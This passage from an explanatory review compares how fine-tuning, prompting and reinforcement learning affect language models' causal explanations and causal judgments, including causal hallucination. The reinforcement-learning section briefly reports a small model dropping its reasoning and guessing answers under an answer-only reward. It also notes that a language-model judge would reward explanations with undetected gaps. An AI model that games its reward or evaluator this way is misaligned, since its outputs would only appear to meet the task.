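Li, Shen and colleagues gave the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 each question with its correct graph and had it write the graph in words, the steps and the answer. They kept the 6,357 outputs whose answer matched CLadder's. Checking only the answer can miss faulty steps. For example, CLadder's solution to the alarm question, as the researchers reprint it, gives the correct answer of 0.32 as the result of a sum that comes to 0.44.

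The training loss is the same as before, with the graph, steps and answer as the target. It penalises a reversed arrow, but it would also penalise a correct graph that lists its arrows in a different order from the target. The researchers therefore added versions of the examples with the variables and arrows shuffled, bringing the total to 25,368. The shuffled versions give the model practice with different orders but add no new problems or reasoning.

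They fine-tuned four models with 7 or 8 billion weights. The table shows their accuracy on 1,906 CLadder questions, compared with the best of five prompting methods and with fine-tuning on the same questions and answers without graphs or steps:

| Model | Prompting | Answers only | Graph, steps and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.9% | 87.3% | 95.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 74.3% | 74.9% | 92.4% |
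| Baichuan2-7B | 52.3% | 69.6% | 72.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.6% | 67.6% | 92.8% |

Training on graphs and steps helped every model, and three of the four gains over training on answers alone are far too large to be chance. But the test questions come from the same benchmark as the training questions, CLadder, and use the same kinds of wording and calculation. On WIQA, which asks how a change would affect a process described in a text, Llama improved only from 52.4% with the best prompt to 55.7% after this training, a difference of seven questions out of 212. Training on answers alone lowered its score to 49.1%, so the graphs and steps may at least have kept it from learning habits that work only on CLadder.

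### Rewarding the answer instead of copying the steps

Reinforcement learning needs no reference steps. The model writes its own reasoning and an answer, a program checks the answer, and training makes the more successful outputs more probable. *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 3, 7 and 32 billion weights, using probability questions about random causal graphs with ten variables.

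The model produced 32 outputs for each question. An output received 0.8 points if its probabilities were within 0.01 of the correct values, and up to 0.2 points for using the required format. The training method, GRPO, reinforces outputs that score above the average for their question.

There were three kinds of questions: what an observation implies about another variable, what would happen if someone set a variable to a given value, and what would have happened in a case where the outcome is partly known. When a model was trained and tested on the same kind, reinforcement learning beat supervised fine-tuning on the first two kinds for the 7- and 32-billion-weight models, but did worse on the third kind at every size. When the training and test questions were of different kinds, reinforcement learning also did better for both larger models.

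The smallest model did worse with reinforcement learning on all three kinds. Before training, it tried to work through the calculation but rarely succeeded, and afterwards it gave an answer without any steps. This is a natural result of the reward, which gives no credit for showing steps. If attempts at reasoning almost never reach the right answer, they score no higher than guesses.

In the larger models, training improved the steps as well as the answers. Lu and colleagues had another language model examine 80 outputs for each kind of question. After training, the larger models were less likely to ignore a dependency between variables or confuse setting a variable with observing it.

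The main comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the supervised models trained on answers alone and wrote no steps. Some of the advantage must come from writing steps, since a 32-billion-weight model prompted to reason, with no further training, did better than one fine-tuned to answer directly.

The method would be harder to apply to explanations like those in WikiWhy, because they have no hidden answer for a program to check. A language-model judge could supply the reward instead, but training would then favour any explanation the judge accepts, including those with missing steps it fails to detect.

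## Which explains causes better, a prompted model or a fine-tuned one?

In two early studies, human raters accepted many more causal explanations from prompted models than from fine-tuned ones, but the prompted models were also much larger. Results are more mixed in later studies that apply both methods to the same model.

### The first two comparisons

On WikiWhy, Ho and colleagues compared GPT-2, which they had fine-tuned on about 7,400 entries, with GPT-3, which saw only four exemplars. The table shows the ratings and scores for each model's best setting:

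| | GPT-2, fine-tuned | GPT-3, prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10% | 66% |
| Valid | 52% | 96% |
| Fluent | 86% | 100% |
| Concise | 88% | 68% |
| Worse than the reference | 92% | 58% |
| Unordered F1 | 0.220 | 0.366 |

GPT-3's lead in correctness is about seven standard errors, which is too large to be due to the small samples. GPT-3 also had the higher F1 score in each of the seven most common topics. Its lead was smallest in music (0.301 against 0.239) and largest in media (0.335 against 0.161).

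The models are closer in F1 score than in ratings. GPT-2 reached 60% of GPT-3's F1 score, but the panel accepted fewer than a sixth as many of its explanations. This is probably because fine-tuning trained GPT-2 to write sentences that resemble the references, which can raise F1 even if the sentences don't explain the link.

GPT-2 did better than GPT-3 only on concision. Ho and colleagues see this as a fault in GPT-3 rather than a strength of GPT-2. GPT-3 sometimes added unnecessary detail, often by defining something mentioned in the prompt.

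The ratings Gao and colleagues collected on e-CARE show a similar gap between fine-tuned models and OpenAI models prompted without examples. They reused the figures Du and colleagues published a year earlier for GPT-2 and human explanations.

| Source of the explanations | Method | Accepted by raters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Fine-tuned | 20% |
| LLaMA 7B | Fine-tuned | 63% |
| FLAN-T5 11B | Fine-tuned | 66% |
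| gpt-3.5-turbo | Prompted | 82% |
| text-davinci-003 | Prompted | 83% |
| GPT-4 | Prompted | 85% |
| People | | 89.5% |

If the raters saw 100 explanations from each model, GPT-4's 19-point lead over FLAN-T5 is about three standard errors. The difference between the two newer fine-tuned models could easily be due to chance.

LLaMA and FLAN-T5 sometimes wrote explanations that repeated the events or were relevant but uninformative, and raters rejected both kinds. Du and colleagues give the example of a rock that dissolves after someone adds it to hydrochloric acid. A good explanation is that acid is corrosive. "The acid dissolved the rock" would repeat the events, and "Hydrochloric acid is a liquid" would be relevant but wouldn't explain why the rock dissolved. The fine-tuned models' explanations were also shorter and less complete than those from the OpenAI models.

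Short explanations can work, since raters accepted 89.5% of e-CARE's short references. But a model that writes several sentences has more chances to include the right principle than a model that writes only one. The raters only had to decide whether an explanation could account for the link, so a few unnecessary sentences would have lowered GPT-4's score very little.

### What else differed between the models

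Neither study isolates the effect of prompting or fine-tuning, because the models they compare also differ in size. The largest version of GPT-2 has 1.5 billion weights, while the original GPT-3 has 175 billion. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's size, but it is presumably much larger than LLaMA 7B or FLAN-T5 11B. Larger models have usually also been trained on more text, so they may encode facts about coal or copper that the smaller models lack and can't learn from a few thousand examples.

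The prompted models had also been fine-tuned. Gao and colleagues report that OpenAI made text-davinci-003 by training its predecessor with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people prefer. OpenAI then trained that model on conversations to make gpt-3.5-turbo. Both studies therefore compare large models trained to answer many kinds of requests with smaller models fine-tuned on one dataset.

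FLAN-T5 could have provided a better comparison. It was already instruction-tuned before Gao and colleagues fine-tuned it, so they could have prompted it to explain e-CARE's pairs with no further training. Its score would then have shown whether training on e-CARE improved its explanations or made them worse.

### A design that would separate size from method

To separate the effects, a researcher could take a small and a large model from the same family, with the same pretraining data, and test each of them both prompted and fine-tuned. If GPT-2 and GPT-3 are treated as such a pair, WikiWhy provides only two of the four results:

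| Correct explanations | Prompted | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | unknown | 10% |
| Large model | 66% | unknown |

The difference of 56 points combines the effects of size and method:

large prompted − small fine-tuned = (large prompted − small prompted) + (small prompted − small fine-tuned)

If GPT-2 scored 4% when prompted with exemplars and GPT-3 scored 75% after fine-tuning, fine-tuning would be better at both sizes, by 6 and 9 points. GPT-3's lead would then come entirely from its size and earlier training. If these two missing scores were 20% and 50% instead, prompting would be better at both sizes. The published results fit either case.

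The design needs two sizes because the best method may depend on size. A small model may not be able to pick up the task from a few exemplars and so may need training. A large model that already explains well may get worse if it learns to imitate short or faulty references. The interaction measures this dependence:

(large fine-tuned − large prompted) − (small fine-tuned − small prompted)

If the interaction is zero, fine-tuning makes the same difference at both sizes. If it is negative, fine-tuning helps the large model less than the small one, or harms it more.

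For a fair test, the examples in the prompt should come from the training set, and the researcher should choose both the prompt and the training settings using separate development data. The same raters should judge all the explanations without knowing which model or method produced them. The test would need about 400 rated explanations per condition to reliably detect a 10-point difference between two of the four conditions, and about 800 per condition to detect a 10-point interaction.

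On e-CARE, raters accepted 63% of the explanations from a fine-tuned LLaMA 7B and 20% of those from a fine-tuned GPT-2. LLaMA 7B has more than 50 times as many weights as the version of GPT-2 that Du and colleagues used, so these results give some idea of how much size matters. The 43-point difference is about twice the gap between LLaMA and GPT-4, which suggests that a fine-tuned model's explanations depend heavily on what the model could do before fine-tuning.

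However, the two figures come from separate studies with different raters. Du and colleagues had three workers judge each of 200 explanations from GPT-2, and Gao and colleagues had their own raters judge LLaMA's. The two groups rated no explanations in common, so we can't correct for one group being stricter. A difference in strictness is unlikely to account for all 43 points, but it makes the exact number unreliable. LLaMA was also trained on far more text than GPT-2, so even a perfect comparison wouldn't show the effect of size alone.

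### The same model with both methods

No published study seems to have completed the two-by-two design for causal explanations, but several have tried both methods on the same model in related tasks, which at least removes the difference in model size.

Of these studies, *Debugging Without Error Messages* (Salmon, Santos and colleagues, 2025) is the closest to causal explanation. It tested whether GPT-3.5 could explain why a student's program caused an error. The mistake in the code is the cause and the failure is the effect, but the model had to find the mistake as well as explain it. The researchers chose 100 programs of at most 20 lines, each with a single mistake, and wrote explanations for 60 of them. In one, they wrote that the code fails "because the forward() function needs to include a numerical value".

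They then tested GPT-3.5 on the other 40 programs in three ways: with an instruction alone, with the instruction and one of the 60 explanations as an example, and with the instruction after fine-tuning on all 60. Three of the researchers rated every response.

| | Instruction only | One example | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 70.8% | 76.7% | 71.7% |
| Identified the cause and a clear fix | 45.0% | 50.8% | 52.5% |
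| Responses with irrelevant information | 7 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 0 of 40 |

The differences in usefulness were not statistically significant, though with only 40 programs the study could easily have missed a real difference of 15 points. Fine-tuning did make the responses shorter, which the single example did not, and it removed the irrelevant information. Most of that information was advice about making the code work in Python 3, although the students were using a teaching language based on Python 2.

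The published test for irrelevant information gives a probability below 0.1% that the differences were due to chance. It apparently treats the three ratings of each response as independent. Counting each response once raises the probability to about 2%, which still suggests a real effect.

The mix of training examples may have limited what the model learned about causes. A quarter of the 60 mistakes were misspelled names, and a tenth were failures to start the programming environment. Rarer mistakes had few examples or none.

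*Tell Me Why* (Zarharan, Wullschleger et al., 2024) used a larger dataset of health claims with explanations by journalists. A model read a summary of a news article, judged whether a claim was true, false, mixed or unproven, and explained its verdict. For example, one false claim was that the Obama administration shut down the Amber Alert system for missing children during a government shutdown. The explanation is that the states run the system and only a federal web page went offline. Such explanations give evidence for a verdict rather than the mechanism behind an event, so the task tests causal explanation less directly.

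The researchers used several models, but people rated both prompted and fine-tuned explanations on the same task only for Vicuna-13B. Raters judged 52 explanations in each condition on seven criteria. Five concerned content: the explanation had to point to the right verdict, omit nothing important, add nothing from outside the article, and contradict neither itself nor the article. The other two required it not to repeat the claim or any other information.

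| | Instruction only | Seven exemplars | Fine-tuned | Journalists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts (average F1 over the four classes) | 47.4 | 54.8 | 70.0 | |
| Similarity to the reference (ROUGE-L) | 16 | 17 | 27 | |
| Met all five content criteria | 51.9% | 67.3% | 42.3% | 25.0% |
| Met all seven criteria | 25.0% | 48.1% | 40.4% | 19.2% |

Fine-tuning gave the best verdicts and the explanations most similar to the references, but raters preferred the explanations that Vicuna wrote after seeing examples. On all seven criteria, those explanations led by only four out of 52, which could easily be chance. On the five content criteria they led by 13, which would happen only about 1% of the time if the methods were equally good.

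The journalists' explanations may be responsible. Half of the explanations contained information that wasn't in the article, probably because the journalists had consulted other sources. A model that imitates them may learn to add claims it has no evidence for. Zarharan and colleagues also point out that the makers of the dataset collected it automatically and reduced nearly 100 kinds of verdict to four, which could have introduced errors. Better training explanations might have changed the result.

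Fine-tuning improved Vicuna's verdicts but not its explanations, so accuracy is a poor guide to how training affects explanations. *Anchored Alignment for Self-Explanations Enhancement* (2024) similarly reports that fine-tuning a model on answers alone raised its accuracy but made its explanations worse. The share of comparisons that its explanations won, minus the share they lost, fell by 15.6 to 30.9 points across the tests. The paper suggests that choosing from a list of answers gives a model no practice in putting its reasoning into words.

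Yang and colleagues, by contrast, found that models with more accurate answers tended to give better explanations. They had trained their models on both, which may be why the two improved together. They left out prompted models, partly because earlier research had found that fine-tuning carries over better to unfamiliar data, so their results can't show whether prompting would have worked as well.

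GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-13B are also old models. Current models may explain most everyday links correctly without examples in the prompt, in which case fine-tuning could improve correctness less and do more harm.

### Where fine-tuning does better

Fine-tuning has a clearer advantage when the output has a fixed format. In one such task, a model gets an everyday event and a type of relation, and writes a short phrase to complete the relation. For example, given the event "someone leaves an umbrella at home" and the relation "effect", the model might write "gets wet".

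*COMET-ATOMIC 2020* (2020) reports that the model BART, after fine-tuning on a collection of such inferences, beat GPT-3 by about 12 points in human ratings. BART had 406 million weights, so GPT-3 was more than 430 times as large. This is the opposite of the result on WikiWhy. The models again differ in more than method, but the comparison shows that a small fine-tuned model can beat a much larger prompted one on a narrow task.

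*Analyzing Commonsense Emergence in Few-shot Knowledge Models* (2021) reports how much training helped a single model, GPT-2 XL, on the same kind of task. The model scored 36.6% with no training on the task. Fine-tuning on three examples of each relation raised the score only to 40.1%, while fine-tuning on the full collection raised it to 72.5%.

The source of the training examples matters too. In *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation* (2021), GPT-3 wrote a large collection of these inferences, and a second model, the critic, filtered out poor ones. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on the rest and had people rate its answers to 1,000 new inputs. The best version beat GPT-3 by more than 10 points, probably because filtering let the smaller model learn mostly from GPT-3's better answers. It also scored 5 points higher than a GPT-2 XL trained on inferences written by people.

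Small models may also need training to write full causal explanations. Muhebwa and Osman (2025), in *Causal Distillation*, fine-tuned three models with fewer than 3 billion weights on GPT-4's explanations of why evidence supports or contradicts claims about the climate. They measured how closely the new explanations matched GPT-4's. Their score pairs each sentence with the most similar sentence in the other explanation and averages the similarities in both directions:

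score = ½ × (average best match for the model's sentences + average best match for GPT-4's sentences)

The fine-tuned models scored between 0.86 and 0.91 out of 1. This is weak evidence about whether training helped, because the study doesn't include the same models before fine-tuning. The score also doesn't measure sentence order or factual accuracy.

The models still made serious causal mistakes. They often skipped steps, for example by mentioning high levels of carbon dioxide without explaining how the gas warms the planet. Sometimes they reversed cause and effect and wrote that higher temperatures lead to more carbon dioxide emissions. A reversed sentence uses nearly the same words as the correct one, so a similarity score may barely reflect the mistake. The student models would also copy any mistakes in GPT-4's explanations.

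Fine-tuned models have also done well at labelling causal relations, which requires no explanation. In the same study that found GPT-4 so good at explaining, Gao and colleagues asked models whether one event in a text had caused another. On the largest of three datasets, RoBERTa, a small fine-tuned classifier, had an F1 score of 62.0, compared with 36.2 for GPT-4. The classifier had learned from its training how rarely two events in these texts are cause and effect, which GPT-4 could not learn from its prompt.

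Fine-tuning can fail badly even on narrow tasks. *PubMedCausal* (2026) tested several models on finding causal statements in biomedical research, before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning usually raised precision, the share of the statements a model picked out that were actually causal. A fine-tuned version of Qwen with 7 billion parameters had the best F1 score of any text-generating model, 0.378. But a fine-tuned DeepSeek model of the same size failed to find a single causal statement, whichever prompt it received. The paper suggests that the DeepSeek model had learned too narrow a pattern of output.

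The time and money a method takes can matter as much as the quality of its explanations. Salmon and colleagues needed little time for fine-tuning, since two people wrote the 60 explanations in less than a working day and the training took under eight minutes. Fine-tuning takes more work when the subject keeps changing. *Automated Root Causing of Cloud Incidents using In-Context Learning with GPT-4* (2024) is about explaining failures in cloud computing services. A fine-tuned model can learn about these services from past incidents, but training and maintaining it is expensive. Putting past incidents in GPT-4's prompt as examples instead lets engineers add a new kind of failure without retraining the model.

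## Does writing out the steps help a model judge what caused what?

In event causality identification, a model reads a text and decides whether one event in it caused another. One test sentence describes a woman who was suspended from her job at a Kraft Foods plant in Philadelphia and returned minutes later with a gun, killing two women and injuring a co-worker. The model should identify a causal relationship between "suspended" and "injuring". Most pairs of events in such texts are not causally related.

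In the early experiments, models often answered yes for pairs of events with no causal link, whether or not they wrote out steps. Writing out steps might help in principle, because a model could look for a mechanism that connects the two events and answer no if it didn't find one.

### Good explanations, poor judgments

Gao and colleagues gave this task to the OpenAI models whose explanations raters had liked so much, and concluded that ChatGPT is a good causal explainer but not a good causal reasoner. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on EventStoryLine, a dataset of news stories:

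| Model | Causal pairs | Non-causal pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 80.0 | 43.1 | 49.6 |
| text-davinci-003 | 74.4 | 67.7 | 68.9 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 80.2 | 54.4 | 59.0 |
| GPT-4 | 94.7 | 41.4 | 51.4 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 59.5 | 83.6 | 79.7 |

GPT-4's figures imply that about 19% of its test pairs were causal. Out of 1,000 pairs, it would answer yes for 178 of the 188 causal ones and 476 of the 812 others, so only 27% of its yes answers would be right. Always answering no would be right 81% of the time.

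This is causal hallucination, and Gao and colleagues think it comes mainly from the text models are trained on. That text is full of causes, often marked by expressions such as "lead to" or "therefore", but writers seldom mention that one event did *not* cause another.

Later training may add to the problem. The researchers trained FLAN-T5-Large on Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences, and its accuracy on EventStoryLine's non-causal pairs fell from 18.6% to 1.5%. In that dataset, only about 10% of the "why" questions contain "not", and the preferred responses use "yes" about twice as often as "no". Either imbalance could explain the drop, but the researchers didn't test them separately.

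Multiple-choice questions can hide causal hallucination. On COPA, GPT-4 picked the right cause or effect out of two options 98.1% of the time. When each option was posed as a yes-or-no question, GPT-4 accepted 97.9% of the true links but rejected only 38.5% of the false ones. A model can pick the more plausible of two options even if it would accept both.

### Exemplars and written reasoning

Exemplars usually made the hallucination worse. These are the results for text-davinci-003 on EventStoryLine:

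| Exemplars in the prompt | Causal pairs | Non-causal pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.4 | 67.7 | 68.9 |
| 4 causal, 2 non-causal | 92.8 | 38.2 | 47.9 |
| 2 causal, 4 non-causal | 98.4 | 18.2 | 32.4 |
| 40 causal, 20 non-causal | 86.1 | 59.1 | 63.4 |
| 4 causal, 48 non-causal | 71.7 | 77.0 | 76.2 |
| 4 causal, 2 non-causal, with reasoning | 97.1 | 41.1 | 50.1 |
| 4 causal, 8 non-causal, with reasoning | 76.8 | 62.4 | 64.7 |

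The model answered yes most often when two thirds of the exemplars had the answer no, so it wasn't just copying the most common answer. Gao and colleagues suggest that exemplars bring out what a model is already good at, in this case recognising causes.

They dismiss the improvement with 48 non-causal exemplars because it trades one kind of error for another, which helps only because most of the test pairs are non-causal. That seems too harsh, since accuracy rose by 9.3 points on non-causal pairs and fell by only 2.7 on causal ones, so the unweighted average of the two also rose, from 71.1% to 74.4%. But each row of the table uses one random selection of exemplars, and another might have given better or worse results.

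On yes-or-no questions made from e-CARE, exemplars also made text-davinci-003 answer yes more often, but there it helped. Without exemplars, the model answered yes too rarely, identifying 41.0% of the true links and rejecting 86.4% of the false ones. With two exemplars of each kind, it identified 74.6% of the true links and rejected 64.1% of the false ones, and overall accuracy rose from 63.7% to 69.3%.

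The researchers also tried chain of thought by adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, without examples. On EventStoryLine, this lowered accuracy to 32.8% for causal pairs and 42.4% for non-causal ones, both below the 50% expected from random guessing. They attribute the drop to poor reasoning, though some outputs may also have ended without a clear answer. On e-CARE, the same phrase made almost no difference (64.0% overall).

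Exemplars with hand-written reasoning again raised accuracy on causal pairs and lowered it on non-causal ones. On EventStoryLine, the reasoning itself may not have caused this, because four causal and two non-causal exemplars gave slightly higher accuracy on both kinds of pair with reasoning than without it. On e-CARE, the reasoning did seem to reduce accuracy on non-causal pairs. With the same numbers of exemplars, adding it lowered accuracy on those pairs from 66.5% to 51.1% and raised accuracy on causal pairs from 72.7% to 84.6%.

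### How a request for steps can presuppose the link

To get an explanation, Gao and colleagues asked "why the cause can lead to the effect?", which assumes the link exists. A model that approaches the yes-or-no question of whether there is a link in the same way will look for a mechanism and treat finding one as evidence that there is.

But finding a mechanism is weak evidence that one event caused another if the model can find one for almost any pair. Two events in one news story usually share people, a place and a time, so a plausible connection is easy to write. Writing steps towards a "no" is harder, because the model has to consider the possible routes from one event to the other and find that each one fails, rather than describe a single mechanism.

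In one of the published examples, a man who had been fired from an accounting firm near Detroit walked into his old office with a shotgun, shot three people and fled. The model was asked whether "fleeing" and "walked" are causally related, and the dataset's answer is no. The model's explanation was that people flee from intimidating situations, that walking into the office was the intimidating situation, and that the walking therefore caused the fleeing. Each step follows from the one before, but nothing in the text suggests that walking into the office intimidated the gunman.

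Inventing a condition in this way was the most common mistake. The researchers examined 100 wrong answers from each of three models and found invented conditions in 45 of GPT-4's and 31 of text-davinci-003's. Errors of general knowledge were less common, with 9 for GPT-4 and 12 for text-davinci-003. Knowing more about the world may make it easier for a model to come up with a connection.

Some of the measured hallucination may be disagreement about the labels. In another example, the first event is that a teacher wants students to think spontaneously, and the second is that "various elimination processes was adopted to achieve that". The dataset labels the pair as not causal, but the model classified it as causal, and it is hard to see why that was wrong.

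The wording of the question also affects the model's judgments. With a prompt based on counterfactuals, text-davinci-003 accepted 98.5% of the causal pairs and rejected only 0.8% of the others. Adding "one-step" to the prompt, to discourage far-fetched connections, changed these figures to 44.4% and 91.7%. This made the model less likely to accept a pair as causal, but no better at telling causes from non-causes. Overall accuracy rose from 68.9% to 84.4%, while the average over the two kinds of pair fell from 71.1% to 68.1%.

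### Measuring causal hallucination

To keep bias apart from skill, Zhao and Yan (2026), in *Generating Effective CoT Traces for Mitigating Causal Hallucination*, define a causal hallucination rate (CHR):

CHR = accuracy on causal pairs − accuracy on non-causal pairs

A model that always says yes has a rate of 100%, and one that always says no has a rate of −100%. For GPT-4 on EventStoryLine, the rate is 94.7 − 41.4 = 53.3%. Random guessing scores zero, the ideal value, because a coin is right about half the time on both kinds of pair. The rate therefore needs a second number beside it, the mean accuracy:

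mean accuracy = (accuracy on causal pairs + accuracy on non-causal pairs) / 2

On this measure, a model that guesses or always gives the same answer scores 50%. GPT-4 scores 68.1%. Zhao and Yan's table lists its score as 51.4%, but that is GPT-4's accuracy over all pairs, most of which are non-causal.

### Training small models on reasoning

Zhao and Yan wanted to reduce the severe causal hallucination in models with at most 1.5 billion weights. Qwen2.5-1.5B accepts 94.7% of EventStoryLine's causal pairs, like GPT-4, but rejects only 11.2% of the non-causal pairs. They fine-tuned such models on traces, which are written reasoning that ends in a yes or a no. No traces existed for this task, so they had larger models write them.

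The researchers first tested three pieces of advice from earlier work, most of it on mathematics. One was to pick the trace with the lowest perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token and measures how unexpected a text is to a model. Another was to keep traces short for small models. The third was to have the small model rewrite the traces in its own words before training on them. The table shows the hallucination rate of Qwen2.5-1.5B on four news topics after training on traces about the other sixteen:

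| Source of the traces | Average length in tokens | CHR | CHR with rewritten traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | | 84.6% | |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 242 | 59.8% | 56.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 317 | 34.7% | 42.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, shown detailed exemplars | 482 | 30.6% | 24.4% |

Choosing traces by perplexity did not help, but longer traces worked better. Zhao and Yan attribute this to the longer traces explaining more of the passage and containing more reasoning steps. However, the biggest improvement, 25 points, came when both the model and the trace length changed, so Llama's traces may have been better for some other reason. Between the two sets of Llama traces, the rate fell by only 4 points.

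Rewriting helped with the shortest and longest traces but hurt with the middle-length ones, the only group whose perplexity it raised (from 2.35 to 2.36). When the researchers changed the rewriting instruction, perplexity for this group fell to 2.34 and the hallucination rate fell to 33.8%. They conclude that rewriting works only if it doesn't raise perplexity. Differences of 0.01 are weak evidence for such a rule. The researchers also report no mean accuracy for these preliminary tests, so the hallucination rate could have fallen just because the model answered "no" more often.

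The final method has these steps:

1. A very large reasoning model, Qwen3-235B, writes two detailed exemplars, one for a causal pair and one for a non-causal pair.
2. Llama-3.1-8B sees these exemplars and writes a trace for every training pair. The researchers keep only traces that reach the right answer.
3. The small model rewrites each trace. If the new version reaches a wrong answer, the original stays.
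4. The small model trains on the result for one epoch.

Llama-3.1-8B also hallucinates causes, which affects what passes the filter in the second step. In the first of five data splits, the training set contains about 85% of the available causal pairs but only 43% of the non-causal ones. The small model therefore learns to identify non-causal pairs mainly from examples that were easy for Llama.

The next table compares this method with simpler ones for Qwen2.5-1.5B. The published rate and mean accuracy are enough to calculate the accuracy on each kind of pair.

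| Method | Causal pairs | Non-causal pairs | CHR | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7% | 11.2% | 83.5% | 53.0% |
| Step-by-step prompt | 86.4% | 16.6% | 69.8% | 51.5% |
| Exemplars with reasoning | 90.1% | 20.5% | 69.6% | 55.3% |
| Training on bare labels | 90.1% | 23.4% | 66.7% | 56.7% |
| Training on traces, not rewritten | 68.2% | 44.8% | 23.4% | 56.5% |
| Training on rewritten traces | 69.1% | 62.9% | 6.3% | 66.0% |

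Prompting and bare labels helped little, while the full method nearly removed the bias and raised mean accuracy by 13 points. Llama-3.2-1B improved similarly: its bias rate fell from 76.4% to 9.1%, and its mean accuracy rose from 55.6% to 63.4%.

The unrewritten traces cut Qwen's hallucination rate by 60 points (or 53, by another figure in the paper's text), but its mean accuracy was no higher than with bare labels. Llama's mean accuracy didn't improve at all with these traces. They mostly taught the models to answer "no" more often. Only the rewritten traces made the models much better at telling the two kinds of pair apart.

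In one test sentence, Heller argues before a judge that an actress should be allowed to stay at a clinic until a judge approves her placement. Before training, Qwen wrote that the sentence implies a causal relationship between the argument and the approval. After training, it wrote that the argument is a request and the approval is a separate future event, which the text doesn't present as a result of the argument.

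The improvement extended beyond the training data. After Qwen was trained on EventStoryLine alone, its mean accuracy rose from 51.5% to 66.8% on Causal-TimeBank and from 52.5% to 64.9% on MAVEN-ERE, two other datasets of the same kind. It also rose from 59.8% to 69.9% on pairs whose events are in different sentences, which the training data didn't include. When the prompt suggested the wrong answer, the trained model's mean accuracy on EventStoryLine fell by only 3 points.

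The trained model is still unreliable. About 18% of EventStoryLine's pairs are causal, and at that proportion only about 29% of the model's yes answers would be right, up from 19% before training. A model can also learn this task without written steps. The fine-tuned BERT that Gao and colleagues tested is less than a tenth of Qwen's size and was trained on labels alone, yet its mean accuracy on the same dataset was 71.6%. Qwen may have gained so little from labels because its training lasted only one epoch and changed only a small set of added weights.

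### Steps that can end in a no

Another way to avoid presupposing a causal link is to prescribe steps that can rule one out. Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, present PC-SubQ, which leads a model through the PC algorithm. This is a standard procedure for inferring causes from correlations, named after its inventors, Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour.

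Their test material is Corr2Cause, a benchmark of short puzzles about unnamed variables. In one of them, A correlates with C, B correlates with C, and A is independent of B. The question is whether it follows that A directly causes C. The algorithm solves it like this:

1. Connect every pair of variables: A–B, A–C and B–C.
2. Remove the connection between any two variables that are independent, either outright or once the values of some others are known. This removes A–B.
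3. Look for two unconnected variables that share a neighbour, here A and B with C. If C caused both, or passed an effect from one to the other, A and B would normally correlate. They don't, so both arrows must point to C: A → C ← B.
4. Give any remaining connections a direction if the opposite one would create another pattern like that in step 3. Here none remain.

So A directly causes C, provided no unmeasured variable influences two of the measured ones. If A and C had been independent, the second step would have removed their connection and the answer would have been no.

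PC-SubQ splits the PC algorithm into seven questions and adds an eighth about the final answer. Each question comes with its own worked examples, and the model sees only the earlier answers it needs. With Google's PaLM 2, the F1 score rose from 0.30 with ordinary chain-of-thought exemplars to 0.64, and accuracy reached 88.7%. Always answering no would give 84.8% accuracy but an F1 of zero. PC-SubQ also had the highest F1 with each of the four other models tested. One of the prompts it outperformed simply told the model to use the PC algorithm.

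The method needs 16 calls to the model per puzzle. Accuracy was close to 100% with up to four variables and dropped with five or six. Accuracy held up when the researchers renamed the variables in the worked examples, whereas models that others had fine-tuned on Corr2Cause did much worse when the names changed. *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026) later improved several models on the same benchmark, also without retraining, by running them in a loop.

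PC-SubQ can't be applied to the Kraft Foods case, because a news report describes one sequence of events without showing which variables correlate. When the correlations are known, an ordinary program can run the PC algorithm without mistakes. Still, the experiment shows that written steps can improve causal judgment when a rule fixes each step in advance and some of the rules remove links.

Training can also improve this kind of formal judgment. In *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 66,603 generated problems of 18 types. Its accuracy on new problems of those types rose from 25.1% to 53.0%, compared with 46.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini without this training. While generating the problems, the researchers found that 58% of those about interventions and counterfactuals could be solved by a simpler calculation that ignores the difference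 between causing and observing. They filtered out many of these to keep the model from relying on that shortcut.

### Newer models

Causal hallucination persists in recent open models. Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026), in *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, asked twelve of them, including Google's Gemma 4, whether one variable directly causes another, and compared the answers with six published causal graphs. If exposure to a virus leads to infection, which leads to a positive test, then exposure causes the positive test only indirectly, and writing out the steps shows why the answer should be no. Yet the models answered yes for 40.0% of such indirect links, compared with 28.2% of pairs with no causal path in either direction or only an indirect path in reverse.

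Exemplars and chain of thought often helped the models find more of the true links, but did not improve precision as much. The two together produced the highest share of false links that a model stated with at least 80% confidence. The pattern was much the same in 2023. Some links counted as false because they are missing from a published graph may still be real.

Some models infer too few causal links rather than too many. Given descriptions of the variables, Llama-3.3-70B found only 7.6% of the true links on average across four of the graphs. When it could choose between the two directions and no link, it found 79.5%, but also reported many more false ones. In their survey, Zhao and colleagues describe "causal neglect" in some Qwen models, which often say there is too little information to infer a link even when the text contains enough. A prompt that makes one model more cautious could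 therefore make another worse.

Comparing answers to several prompts is more promising than relying on one. When Kumar and colleagues kept only the links that at least four of five prompts supported, precision for the larger models rose from 25.0% to 33.1%, while the F1 score hardly changed.

Some evidence favours written reasoning. In *Benchmarking LLMs for Pairwise Causal Discovery in Biomedical and Multi-Domain Contexts*, Anuyah, Shajee-Mohan and colleagues (2026) had 13 open models decide whether a text states a causal link. They report that, of four kinds of prompt, the one containing examples with reasoning worked best. But the best model averaged only 49.6% across all the prompts. Missing answers counted as wrong, so the examples may have helped partly by getting the models to answer in the required form.

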